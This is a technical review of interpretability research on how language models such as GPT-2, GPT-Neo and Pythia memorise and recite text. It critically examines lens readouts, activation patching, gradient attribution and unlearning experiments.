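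The final probability separates the groups well partly because of how the researchers formed them. They sorted idioms by whether the model completed them correctly, and confident predictions are correct more often. A Wikipedia prefix also has many reasonable continuations, so even a perfect model would be less sure of the next word. A better control would be text that a model completes just as confidently without having memorised it, such as a sequence of consecutive numbers. If its curves looked the same, the two phases would be a feature of confident prediction in general.

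The higher starting ranks of memorised idioms may have a similarly ordinary explanation. Haviv and colleagues suggest that shallow patterns, such as common word pairs, promote other predictions quickly, while the model must process the whole prefix to complete an idiom. They also considered word frequency but found only a weak correlation with rank in the first layer (−0.22 in GPT-2 medium). But as in the Pythia comparison, a few very common words dominate the raw counts and can hide a real effect.

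The type of word could also matter. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, tracked predictions in four models and found that words like "the" first become the top prediction at around layer 5 of 32 in Pythia 6.9B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. Idioms tend to end in nouns such as "milk" and "molehill", whereas the word after a random Wikipedia prefix is often "the" or "of".

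### Zeroing MLP contributions

Because the logit lens only observes the layers, Haviv and colleagues also intervened in them. They took 100 idioms that GPT-2 medium had memorised and removed parts of the MLP output in windows of one to three consecutive layers. The output of each MLP block is a sum of 4,096 smaller contributions:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(a_\ell) = \sum_{j=1}^{4096} m_j\,v_j$$

The vectors $v_j$ are fixed in the weights, and the numbers $m_j$ depend on the current input. In one version of the test, the researchers set the 10 largest contributions in each layer to zero. In the other, they kept those 10 and set the remaining 4,086 to zero.

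Removing the 4,086 smaller contributions from the first layer changed the predicted token for all 100 idioms. The effect fell steeply until about layer 10 of 24, then slowly. In layers 2 to 4, the removal lowered the target's rank by 60 places on average. In the upper layers it rarely changed the prediction, though removing these contributions from three layers could still lower the target's probability by up to 33%. Removing only the 10 largest contributions had a large effect only in the first layer.

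This partly resolves the doubt about the shape of the curves, because removing a low window of layers and removing a high one should do similar damage if every layer added equally to the lead. The lower layers matter more for which token ranks first, although some of the difference may arise because an error in layer 3 alters the input to 21 later layers and an error in layer 22 to only two.

The result for the first layer probably has little to do with memory. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, removed each of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers in turn and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. The first layer was crucial, but removing any other made almost no difference.

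A likely reason is that the later layers need the first MLP block's output to represent the words in the prefix properly. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 small this output acts as an "effective embedding", a richer replacement for the original embedding from the lookup table. Deleting the original embedding from the residual stream after that block has run slightly improves the model's predictions, lowering the loss from 3.047 to 3.044. If GPT-2 medium works similarly, zeroing its first MLP block would prevent it from completing an idiom, wherever the idiom was stored.

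Layers 2 to 10 are more interesting, because Belrose and colleagues found that ordinary text hardly depends on any single one of them in Pythia. Idioms may be more fragile than ordinary text, but the two experiments used different models and measures. Haviv and colleagues also removed up to three layers' contributions at once and replaced them with zeros, which can itself cause damage. Repeating their interventions on Wikipedia text in GPT-2 medium, with average values in place of zeros, would show how much of the damage is specific to idioms.

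### Facts, and a late fall in probability

Haviv and colleagues then repeated the layer readout in GPT-2 medium with factual statements such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French". They used a dataset that leaves out many easily guessed facts, and kept only statements that end with the answer and have only one listed correct answer. GPT-2 medium completed 786 of these and failed on 17,069.

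The 786 showed the same two phases as the idioms. The rank was low by layer 16 of 24, and the probability then rose quickly. But the probability fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers.

Haviv and colleagues attribute the fall to statements with more than one good ending. In 82 of the 100 statements they checked by hand, the model's top five tokens included at least two correct continuations. This explains why the final probability is modest, but not why it was three times as high two layers earlier. The last layers may introduce the alternatives. If so, upper layers can reduce confidence in a recalled token as well as increase it.

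The reading of 0.62 may also be too high. The study's formula multiplies the hidden state by the output matrix without the final normalisation. If the actual computation also left it out, a hidden state with a larger norm would produce larger logits and make the prediction look more confident without adding information. The zeroing experiment doesn't have this problem, because it measured the model's real output.

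### Can a lens read the lower layers?

The main objection to candidate promotion is that the logit lens can miss a token if a lower layer represents it in different coordinates from the final layer. As the coordinates change from layer to layer, "milk" would move up the ranking even if the model had identified the word much earlier. Recall would then form earlier than the curves suggest.

Belrose and colleagues found that representations do drift in this way, and that the logit lens fails badly in some models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token. They say it works "reasonably well for GPT-2", so the idiom results for that model are more reliable than they would be for GPT-Neo. The BERT results are more doubtful, because the method suits models that normalise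 the input to each block but not the residual stream itself, and BERT normalises the stream after every block.

Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a small translation step for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\gamma(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Belrose and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better from intermediate layers.

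In one of their examples, which concerns memorised text, they gave Pythia 12B the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. After the model had processed "It was the best of times", the tuned lens showed very confident predictions in the lower layers. There was no long run of layers in which the right word ranked first with a low probability, so the model seems to have formed and expressed its recall in nearby layers. This is the opposite of the idiom pattern, though it is only one passage in one model.

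The tuned lens is also biased. It is trained to predict the model's final output from a hidden state, so it learns to use any clue that helps, even if the model has not yet computed that output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises the criticism that it tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps. For example, if a hidden state only identified the passage as Dickens, the tuned lens might predict the next word from it, even if the model did so ten layers later.

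The tuned lens and the logit lens can give opposite results for the same lower layers. Using the tuned lens on Pythia 6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, and that the model replaced about 80% of these predictions by the final layer. With the logit lens, the top predictions were mostly rare tokens. To check whether the tuned lens had created the preference for common words, they retrained it with the influence of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent prediction in the lower layers.

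Newer methods have not settled the matter. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state according to its average effect on later outputs. Its readings are still mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. In an informal test on GPT-2 small and medium, the Jacobian lens did worse than the plain logit lens at almost every layer.

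Even when the lens reads a layer accurately, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model needs may never appear as a top-ranked token (*PatchLens*, 2026). For idioms, the safest conclusion is that the target usually ranks first by the middle layers of GPT-2, where the lens is more reliable. The average ranks in the thousands near the input are much weaker evidence.

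Gupta and colleagues also found a two-step pattern in multiple-choice questions, where memorised text plays no obvious part. The valid options (such as A, B, C and D) reached the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the choice between them came later. They confirmed this without a lens by copying hidden states from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", into a multiple-choice one. Pythia 6.9B still answered with a letter after a copy in the lower layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a copy in the upper layers. It therefore seems common for transformers to predict text by finding candidates first and choosing one later.

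The idiom tests also cover only one word, and later words may behave differently. For facts with three-token answers in Pythia 6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the first token became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 27 of 32, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. If long passages behave the same way, the model does not recall a passage at any single layer.

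### Stock phrases and facts in GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, does not use the lens. A researcher adds random noise to the embedding of a prefix token instead of changing the word. Given "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, predicts "Paris" with a probability of about 93%. Adding noise to "Eiffel" lowers that to about 10%. The researcher then restores one hidden state at a time from the run without noise. In the lower layers, restoring the state at "Eiffel" brings "Paris" back, while in the higher layers restoring the state at the last position does. The layer where this changes shows roughly where attention has moved the information needed for the prediction to the last position.

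An informal experiment with about 40 prompts compared this changeover for stock phrases and facts. It came at around layers 10 to 15 for stock phrases and around layer 30 for facts. But the stock phrases were a mixed group. Strings such as ".co.uk" and the digits of pi changed over at layers 7 to 13, and English phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia" at layers 15 to 22. Idioms are most like the English phrases, and layers 15 to 22 of 48 are at about the same relative depth as layers 8 to 11 of GPT-2 medium. The steep drop in effect in the zeroing experiment ended at about the same depth.

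Forty hand-picked prompts can't establish a general rule, and the stock phrases and facts differ in other ways. The stock phrases were easier for GPT-2 XL, and the facts usually had more words between the noisy token and the end of the prefix, though a few checks suggested that this distance made little difference. The noise was five times as strong as in the original causal-tracing study, but the pattern held with somewhat weaker and stronger noise.

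The changeover marks the earliest point at which recall could form. If a phrase is irreducible, its last word can't reliably rank first until information from the whole prefix has reached the last position. Recall may form later than that, because the information could be the answer itself or only a cue that later layers turn into an answer. For English stock phrases in GPT-2 XL, recall therefore forms no lower than about a third of the way up the stack.

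## Paragraphs in GPT-Neo: rare tokens and a head in a low layer

Completing an idiom takes one word, so the idiom experiments can't show what a longer recitation depends on. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied 50-token continuations in GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. They looked for the prefix tokens and weights that matter most for reciting a passage.

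They started with 13,450 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile, which they call paragraphs, though some are pieces of code. They gave GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each and counted how many of the next 50 it reproduced before its first mistake. This count, the exact match, is stricter than the memorisation score because it ignores correct tokens after an error. GPT-Neo reproduced all 50 tokens of 442 paragraphs, which make up the memorised group. The non-memorised group contains the 12,422 paragraphs with an exact match of 10 or less. The other 586 fall in between.

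The memorised examples in the study are mostly boilerplate: newsletter sign-up forms from *TIME* and *The Nation*, a Major League Baseball trademark notice, and navigation code from web pages. The researchers had removed very repetitive paragraphs and those containing words such as "license" and "copyright", but the most common remaining paragraph still occurs 40,382 times in the Pile.

### Changing one token of the prefix

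To find out which parts of a prefix matter, Stoehr and colleagues replaced its tokens one at a time with a random token from the vocabulary and regenerated the continuation each time. The *TIME* prefix contains the phrase "enter a valid email address" and ends with "promotional offers via email from". Replacing the first "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, cut the exact match by 45 tokens. The model still recited the first five tokens of the continuation correctly before departing from the memorised text.

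Most replacements had a much smaller effect. Changing one token reduced the exact match by an average of 12.19 tokens across all prefix positions in 50 memorised paragraphs. In 50 non-memorised paragraphs, the average reduction was 33.12 tokens, measured against the model's original continuation rather than the true text. In both groups, changing tokens near the end of the prefix had a larger effect. A small part of the prefix can therefore trigger a memorised paragraph, whereas for the idiom tests the researchers chose prefixes in which every word was needed.

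Stoehr and colleagues suggest that memorised paragraphs are more "baked" into the model, while other text easily changes to an equally likely alternative. The second point alone may explain the difference, because any disturbance can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens, whether or not memory is involved. The measure also magnifies small differences, because one changed token ends the count. If every generated token had the same independent chance of changing, chances of 1.1% and 5.2% would produce the two averages. Like the idiom study, this one had no control text that the model predicts just as confidently but has not memorised.

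A large drop in exact match doesn't always mean that recall has failed. The continuation of *The Nation*'s form begins "three actions in your inbox every week", followed by a thank-you message and an offer of subscriptions. After a change to the prefix, the model's exact match was 0, even though it only replaced "three actions" with "03" and recited the rest word for word.

The study describes the altered continuations as mostly valid and treats them as acceptable paraphrases. One version of the newsletter plausibly introduces The D.C. Brief as a weekly publication about Washington, but the trademark notice turned into nonsense about "the Koehlers" and Yamaha. Changing a single token can apparently lead the model to produce either another sensible text or nonsense.

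### Gradients by layer

Stoehr and colleagues then used gradient attribution to look for the weights involved. They fed the model the true paragraph and computed its average loss on the continuation:

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The loss is low when the model gives the true tokens high probabilities. The researchers divided each layer into 50 components: four matrices for each of the 12 heads (query, key, value and output) and two for the MLP block. The score of component $c$ in layer $\ell$ is the largest absolute derivative among its weights:

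$$s_{\ell,c} = \max_d \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_{\ell,c,d}}\right|$$

They averaged these scores over 50 paragraphs from each group. The appendix gives their sums by layer, including figures for partly memorised paragraphs:

| Exact match | Layers 0–5 | Layers 6–11 | All layers | Share in layers 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 15.54 | 37.47 | 53.01 | 29% |
| 11–29 | 10.83 | 16.30 | 27.14 | 40% |
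| 30–49 | 7.67 | 6.64 | 14.30 | 54% |
| 50 | 5.70 | 4.01 | 9.71 | 59% |

The study counts layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second of the model's 12 layers.

In the paper's appendix, gradients are smaller for memorised paragraphs than for non-memorised ones in every layer, from layer 0 (0.56 against 1.25) to layer 11 (0.27 against 3.47). The caption of the main gradient figure also describes them as smaller in the lower layers, but the abstract describes them as larger there. The abstract is right only about the lower layers' share of the total gradient. The lower half of the model accounts for 59% of the total for memorised text and 29% for non-memorised text.

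The totals for memorised text are small because confident predictions produce small gradients. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor would leave each layer's share unchanged, so something else must increase the lower layers' share.

Much of the change comes from layers 6 to 8, where a peak disappears. These layers hold 52% of the total for non-memorised paragraphs and 28% for memorised ones. Without them, the lower half's share would be 61% for non-memorised paragraphs and 81% for memorised ones, so a smaller shift would remain. The type of text could still explain it, because newsletter forms and web code differ from ordinary prose in more ways than memorisation. The steady trend across the four groups doesn't rule this out, since more predictable text also tends to have a higher exact match.

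Stoehr and colleagues say the pattern agrees with the idiom study by Haviv and colleagues, but that study tracked how the recalled word's rank changed from layer to layer, and gradients don't measure rank. The gradient in layer 1 can be large even if recall forms in layer 8, because every later layer builds on what layer 1 adds to the residual stream.

### The contrastive objective

To find weights that matter for memorised text but not for other text, the researchers defined an objective with two parts:

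$$\mathrm{CO}(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}(x^{M};\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x^{N}),\,p_{\theta_0}(x^{N})\big)$$

Minimising the first term raises the loss on a memorised paragraph $x^M$. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It penalises any change from the original weights' ($\theta_0$) predictions for a batch of non-memorised paragraphs $x^N$.

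The highest scores included the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1, which had also stood out with the plain loss. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. At the original weights the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The contrastive objective therefore has the same gradient there as the loss on the memorised paragraph, with the opposite sign. If the researchers computed the scores at the original weights, the non-memorised batch had no influence on them.

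### Head 2 in layer 1

A head's value matrix determines what it copies from the tokens it attends to. For the newsletter paragraph, Stoehr and colleagues calculated how strongly the loss depended on the values at each prefix position. In head 2, the loss depended strongly on the values at distinctive words such as "Subscribe" and "Washington", and weakly on those at neighbours such as "of" and the full stop. The head's attention followed a similar pattern, while heads 3 to 11 in the same layer attended more to punctuation and common words.

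To test this on more text, the researchers ranked the 50 prefix tokens of each paragraph from rarest to most frequent in their corpus and added up the attention that each head gave to each rank over 1,000 paragraphs. Head 2's attention had a correlation of −0.97 with corpus frequency, the strongest correlation among the layer's 12 heads.

The correlation of −0.97 between token frequency and attention comes from sums over 1,000 paragraphs, which cancel most of the variation between paragraphs. If the correlation in each paragraph were only −0.13 and the rest were independent noise, the sums would still have a correlation of about −0.97. The result is good evidence that the head attends more to rarer tokens, but provides little evidence of how strongly frequency affects attention in any one paragraph.

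The preference is not specific to recall. The correlation holds across all 1,000 paragraphs, and more than half of these must be non-memorised, since the collection has only 442 memorised ones. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) examined four translation models and found in each a first-layer head that points to the least frequent words. In models trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a sufficiently uncommon one. It was also by far the most important head in its layer. Rare words carry much of a sentence's meaning, so a transformer may learn to collect them for many purposes.

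### The signature hypothesis

Stoehr and colleagues propose that the model turns a paragraph's rare words into a signature and uses it to look the paragraph up in memory. They call this signature a "bag" of rare words, meaning it would record which words occur but not their order. For the newsletter, head 2 would gather "Subscribe", "Washington" and "email" into one vector and add it to the residual stream. Later layers would respond to that combination by promoting "TIME".

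The first step has support, because the head gathers information from rare tokens and the loss is sensitive to its weights. The lookup is only a hypothesis, because no experiment in the study shows that the head's output identifies a paragraph or that any later component uses that output to find one.

The token-replacement results also don't fit a simple bag of rare words well. The newsletter prefix contains "email" twice, so replacing the first one leaves the word in the bag, but the recitation still broke off. Most tokens in a vocabulary of about 50,000 are rare, so nearly every random replacement would add a new rare word to the signature, and head 2 would probably attend to it. Yet memorised paragraphs lost only 12 of their 50 tokens on average. So the lookup would have to work despite most false entries and also depend on the positions of some words.

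A more direct test would be to copy head 2's output from the newsletter into a run on the baseball notice. If the output works as a signature, the model should become more likely to produce the newsletter's continuation. Shuffling the rare words while leaving the common ones in place would test whether order matters.

A general-purpose head could still help recall passages that are stored elsewhere in the model. This would fit a result from *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Pythia 160M learned to recite new passages while its attention weights stayed frozen. *Guess or Recall?*, by Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, raises a different doubt, because its analysis of Pythia suggests that the lower layers mainly help produce text that the model can guess from the prefix.

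### Removing a head and swapping activations

Stoehr and colleagues did not remove head 2 and check whether GPT-Neo could still recite memorised text. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test on the Pythia models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, using prefixes and continuations of 32 tokens. They set the weights of one head at a time to zero in the three attention layers that looked most relevant. Most heads had little effect, but removing head 0 of the first layer in Pythia 1B left only 6 of 64 memorised sequences extractable.

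The head was important for other text too. Without it, the loss on control sequences rose by about 0.25, so the typical probability of the true next token fell by 22%. Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt, since a 7% chance of error at each token would leave only about a tenth of 32-token continuations intact. In Pythia 1.4B and larger models, the same search found no single head with a comparable effect. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) likewise found that removing quite different sets of heads can suppress recitation, which counts against the idea that one head is indispensable.

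In GPT-Neo, activation patching did not single out head 2 either; the paper reports that it points to other components. For each of 50 memorised paragraphs, Stoehr and colleagues took the prefix position where a replacement did the most damage. They swapped a head's query, key or value at that position between the intact and the altered run, then measured the change in loss at the first generated token that the replacement had affected. A related test at the same positions found large gradients for queries and keys in layer 2. These results fit poorly with the paper's statement elsewhere that its different methods point to similar components.

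Copying one activation from the altered run into the intact run changed the loss by roughly 0.08 at most, equivalent to a fall of about 8% in the token's probability, but copying one from the intact run into the altered run changed the loss by up to about 0.6. The other heads can apparently make up for most of what one head loses when everything else is intact.

The gradients and the patching results can both be correct. A head uses the same value matrix $W_V$ at every position, so the gradient for that matrix is a sum over positions:

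$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_V} = \sum_i h_i\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i}\right)^{\!\top}$$

Here $h_i$ is the head's input at position $i$, and $v_i$ is the value vector it computes there. A head that collects a little information from many words can have a large total even if patching the value at one position has little effect. Patching a single position is better at finding a head that depends on one particular word. Neither method shows what happens when the whole head is removed.

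### Unlearning with 0.1% of the weights

Stoehr and colleagues also tested their attribution by changing the weights. Leaving out the embedding and output matrices, they selected the 0.1% of weights (about 85,000) with the largest gradients under the contrastive objective and trained only those for ten steps. For comparison, they separately trained all the eligible weights and a random 0.1%.

They ran the experiment with two goals, unlearning and editing. Unlearning only required the model to stop reciting the memorised paragraph, while editing required it to learn one of the altered continuations from the token-replacement test instead. The table gives the average exact match afterwards. Before the experiment, it was 50 for both groups, because the researchers again compared non-memorised text with the model's own original output.

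| Goal | Weights trained | Memorised | Non-memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | All | 26.90 | 45.11 |
| Unlearning | Top 0.1% by gradient | 26.75 | 45.84 |
| Unlearning | Random 0.1% | 49.80 | 44.86 |
| Editing | All | 25.65 | 37.57 |
| Editing | Top 0.1% by gradient | 33.65 | 38.67 |
| Editing | Random 0.1% | 49.80 | 44.86 |

For unlearning, changing the selected weights worked as well as changing all of them, while changing random weights had almost no effect on the memorised text. The effect was partial, since the model still produced about 27 correct tokens before its first mistake. It may also have resumed the recitation after that mistake, as in the example from *The Nation*. Editing worked less well with the selected weights than with all of them, and it did more damage to other text.

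The random control has identical results for both goals to two decimal places, which is very unlikely if it was trained towards different goals. Either one set of results was reported twice, or changing the random weights had no measurable effect. In that second case, the loss of about five tokens in non-memorised text has some other cause.

Even a sound random control would be easy to beat. Adam, the training algorithm used here, scales its steps so that at first each selected weight moves by about the same distance $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient $g_i$. For a small step that raises the loss on the memorised paragraph, the change is approximately:

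$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \eta\sum_{i\in S}|g_i|$$

The set $S$ contains the weights that the researchers allow to change. Choosing the weights with the largest gradients maximises this sum for a set of that size, so the selected weights should beat random ones regardless of where the paragraph is stored. A stricter control would use weights with equally large gradients for a different paragraph. If changing those worked just as well, the selected weights would be sensitive points in the network rather than the place where this paragraph is stored.

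The test also gives little evidence about head 2. The researchers picked the 85,000 weights from the whole network, and the head's value matrix has only about 49,000, so at least some of those they picked must lie outside it. Eichin and colleagues say the GPT-Neo study removed memorisation by fine-tuning a single head, but the study contains no such experiment.

### Does a successful edit show where text is stored?

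Stoehr and colleagues designed their unlearning test partly in response to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which warned that changing a component can alter a model's behaviour as intended even if the change was unnecessary or would have worked better elsewhere. The random control partly addresses necessity by showing that changing an arbitrary set of weights is not enough, but it doesn't show that the selected set is the only one that works.

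*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) looked for alternatives in a different setting, the truthfulness of a model's answers. The researchers picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the best possible intervention on each. Five of the heads each worked as well as a set of 16 that an earlier method had selected, though none of the five stood out for how much information about truthfulness it contained. If several heads can each control the same behaviour, success with one of them can't identify where the model represents that behaviour. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) similarly found in controlled experiments that modifying specific parameters does not reliably remove knowledge.

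All this work is difficult because nobody knows the true location in advance. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by planting information in weights they chose. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. Training on each group of profiles could change only that group's 5% of the eligible weights, which were scattered at random through the network. They then applied several unlearning methods and checked whether the weights that held the information had changed more than the others. On their scale, 1 means perfect targeting and 0.5 means chance.

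The SimNPO method suppressed email addresses in the 1B model almost as well as a method that had access to the correct weights, but it scored 0.515 for targeting, compared with 0.915 for the informed method. This difference became visible after further training on other personal data, when the model treated with SimNPO leaked more of the supposedly forgotten addresses. The two methods were equally resistant for numerical details such as phone numbers.

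An unlearning method can therefore suppress information while barely targeting the weights that store it. Stoehr and colleagues measured only what GPT-Neo produced after ten training steps, so their result can't show whether the training erased a paragraph or blocked its recall.

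## New passages inserted into Pythia: models with and without the memory

The experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo couldn't show what a model would have predicted if it had not been trained on the memorised text. Huang, Yang and Potts tested this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by training pairs of Pythia models that differ almost only in whether their training data included certain passages. They then moved hidden states from one model to the other.

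### One checkpoint, trained twice

Huang and colleagues started from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through Pythia's original training, and trained two models from it on the same stretch of the Pile. They left the text unchanged for the control model. For the treatment model, they replaced a few examples at regular intervals with new passages, which made up less than 0.04% of the training data in the main experiments.

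The 100 passages, each 256 tokens long, came from news reports, Wikipedia, scientific papers, quotations from novels and code in three new programming languages. They were too recent to be in the Pile, and a search confirmed that none shared more than 50 characters with it. The researchers also shuffled the tokens of each passage to make a second set with the same vocabulary but almost no predictable structure.

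To measure recall, they prompted a model with runs of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from all over a passage and counted how many tokens it continued correctly before its first mistake. The score is the highest count from any prompt. A passage yields hundreds of prompts, so even a model that had never seen the passage would probably score above zero.

### The illusion of one-shot memory

Some sequences that a model recites seem to occur only once or twice in its training data. Huang and colleagues checked how common this is in Pythia 6.9B, using 2,500 memorised sequences from the Pile. They estimated that 94% of these occur at least once per 5 million training examples, or about 20 times in the 98 million examples of the deduplicated Pile. They then read through the remaining 6% and found four patterns:

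| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard lines of code that repeat a variable name given in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | A Bible passage that also circulates with different punctuation or spacing |
| Induction | 17% | Rows of numbers in which each entry is one higher than in the row above |
| Composition | 8% | A list of medical abbreviations, each followed by its full form |

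The model did memorise the Bible passage, but from many slightly different copies that an exact search doesn't count. For the other patterns, the model can predict much of the continuation from the prompt. Checkpoints from before the model was trained on such a sequence could often already produce it, or something very close.

The researchers also tested one-shot memory directly. They put a passage into a single batch, trained the 2.8B and 6.9B models for 200 steps, and repeated this with 16 passages. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimiser's momentum keeps pushing the weights in the same direction. With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9B model reproduced an average of 12 tokens at its peak. For shuffled passages, the average was about 5, whatever the size of the model or the batch.

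Even these figures are probably too high for real training. The learning rate was about twice Pythia's own at that stage, and a newly started optimiser gives the first batches extra influence. The batches were also small, so the passage made up one in 128 of the tokens in its batch. In Pythia's original training, where each batch had 1,024 examples of 2,048 tokens, it would have made up about one in 9,400.

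Models trained from scratch also need repetition. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on web text and books, repeating groups of 500 book excerpts between 1 and 128 times. Given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, no model reproduced the next 50 after fewer than 8 exposures. After 8 exposures, the 8B model did so for two excerpts and the smaller models for none. After 128 exposures, the 8B model recited 8,000 tokens without an error for 248 of the 500 excerpts.

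A few exposures to a passage can change a model's predictions without enabling it to recite the passage. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text with and without inserted passages. An 8B model gave detectably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages it had seen 4 times, but exact recall started to differ only at 16 exposures. The one-shot illusion therefore concerns long exact recitation, and is little evidence about whether a single exposure changes a model's predictions.

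One result from Nguyen and colleagues seems to contradict it. They found that their largest one-layer model, once it had learned to memorise other random strings, could memorise some new 100-bit ones after a single exposure. But 100 random bits carry about as much information as six or seven tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, which isn't far from the five shuffled tokens that Pythia retained.

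### Later checkpoints memorise more

Huang and colleagues next inserted passages into Pythia's training at three checkpoints, after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps. Before inserting the passages, they rebuilt the optimiser's running averages by training on a million ordinary examples, so that the first batches had no advantage. Later checkpoints could then recite longer text. The 2.8B model memorised more than the 160M model, although it saw each passage 20 times and the smaller model saw it 40 times.

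Both models generally memorised ordinary passages better than shuffled ones. At the lower of two insertion rates, the only exception was the 2.8B model after 10,000 steps. A model that already predicts English well has less to store, which explains the advantage of ordinary text. Later checkpoints were also better at memorising shuffled text, which this doesn't explain, because knowledge of English helps little there.

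Nguyen and colleagues' experiments suggest a reason. They repeatedly copied a one-layer model during its training, froze each copy's attention weights and trained only its MLP on new random strings. Copies learned better when their attention output distinguished the strings more clearly. Attention can apparently learn a general way of identifying sequences, which makes any new sequence easier to store. The same may happen in Pythia.

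The results for shuffled text also help test the idea, suggested by the rare-token head in GPT-Neo, that models look up passages by an unusual combination of words. Huang and colleagues argue that if a unique identifier were enough, the models should have memorised more of the shuffled passages, which are full of unusual combinations. This is evidence that lookup isn't the whole explanation, but it could still be a first step. A model could identify a shuffled passage perfectly and still recite little of it, because it has to store every token without grammar to help predict the next one.

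### Which tokens depend on the trigger?

To find out how a recitation depends on the prefix, Huang and colleagues used activation patching on 50 inserted sequences in Pythia 160M, which has 12 layers. The test works on one continuation token at a time:

1. The treatment model reads the prefix and the part of the continuation that comes before the token being tested.
2. The researchers replace one hidden state, at one prefix position and one layer, with the state from the same place in a run on random Pile text.
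3. They check whether the model still predicts the memorised token.
4. They repeat this with other random texts, and then for every other layer and prefix position.

If $p_l$ is the share of replacements at location $l$ after which the model still predicts the memorised token, the dependency score of the $t$-th continuation token is:

$$d_t = 1 - \min_{l} p_l$$

The printed formula has a maximum where this one has a minimum. That must be a slip, because the paper says the first continuation token always scores 1, and with a maximum it would not always do so.

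Suppose the researchers test three locations with ten replacements each. The memorised token survives all ten replacements at the first location, seven at the second and two at the third. The lowest survival rate is 0.2, so the token's score is 0.8. If the next token survives every replacement at every location, its score is 0.

Many continuation tokens did not depend on the prefix in this sense, and later tokens depended on it less often than earlier ones. Tokens often depended on whatever governs them grammatically. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening bracket, and a direct object on its verb. In text without clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prefix, especially its rarer words. A check on 50 memorised Pile sequences in Pythia 6.9B gave similar results.

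Huang and colleagues conclude that the model memorises only some of the tokens and fills in the rest with its general knowledge of language. The test can't establish this, because it doesn't change the tokens already recited. When the model predicts the twentieth token of the continuation, its input contains the 19 memorised tokens before it as well as the original prefix. Those 19 may be enough to keep the recitation going, just as an 8-token prompt from the middle of a passage can start one. A token could therefore score 0 and still be memorised.

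Redundancy causes a second problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares it to an OR gate, in which either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. If "Dursley" and "Privet" can each trigger the next word alone, replacing only one leaves the recitation intact, so both seem irrelevant. Replacing several positions at once would reveal such cases.

### How abstract is the trigger?

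Where a token did depend on the prefix, the dependency often reached the middle layers. At layer 4 of Pythia 160M's 12 layers (counting from 0), one prefix position still mattered on average, so a later layer still reads from that position. The model therefore does not gather all the information from the prefix in one place near the input, which fits the evidence from idioms that recall needs a substantial share of the layers to form.

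Huang and colleagues describe the trigger as a set of abstract states spread over several tokens. Rewording the prefix gives better evidence of abstraction than depth alone, because a hidden state in the middle of the model can still carry the identity of its own word. Pythia 6.9B completed the opening sentence of *Harry Potter* correctly when the prompt began with "The Dursley family", and even when it concerned a Mr and Mrs Slytherin at number twenty-one. The researchers report that substituting words with similar meanings preserved recitation more often than substituting random words.

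The examples are inconsistent, however. The model also recited the sentence when the Dursleys were "delighted to assert" that they were perfectly normal, but it generated a new ending when they were "glad to say" something. A trigger that depended only on meaning should treat these two versions alike. Perhaps the prefix contains many word-level cues, and enough of them together trigger the recitation. Similar words also start with similar vectors, so a substitution can work without any abstract representation of the sentence.

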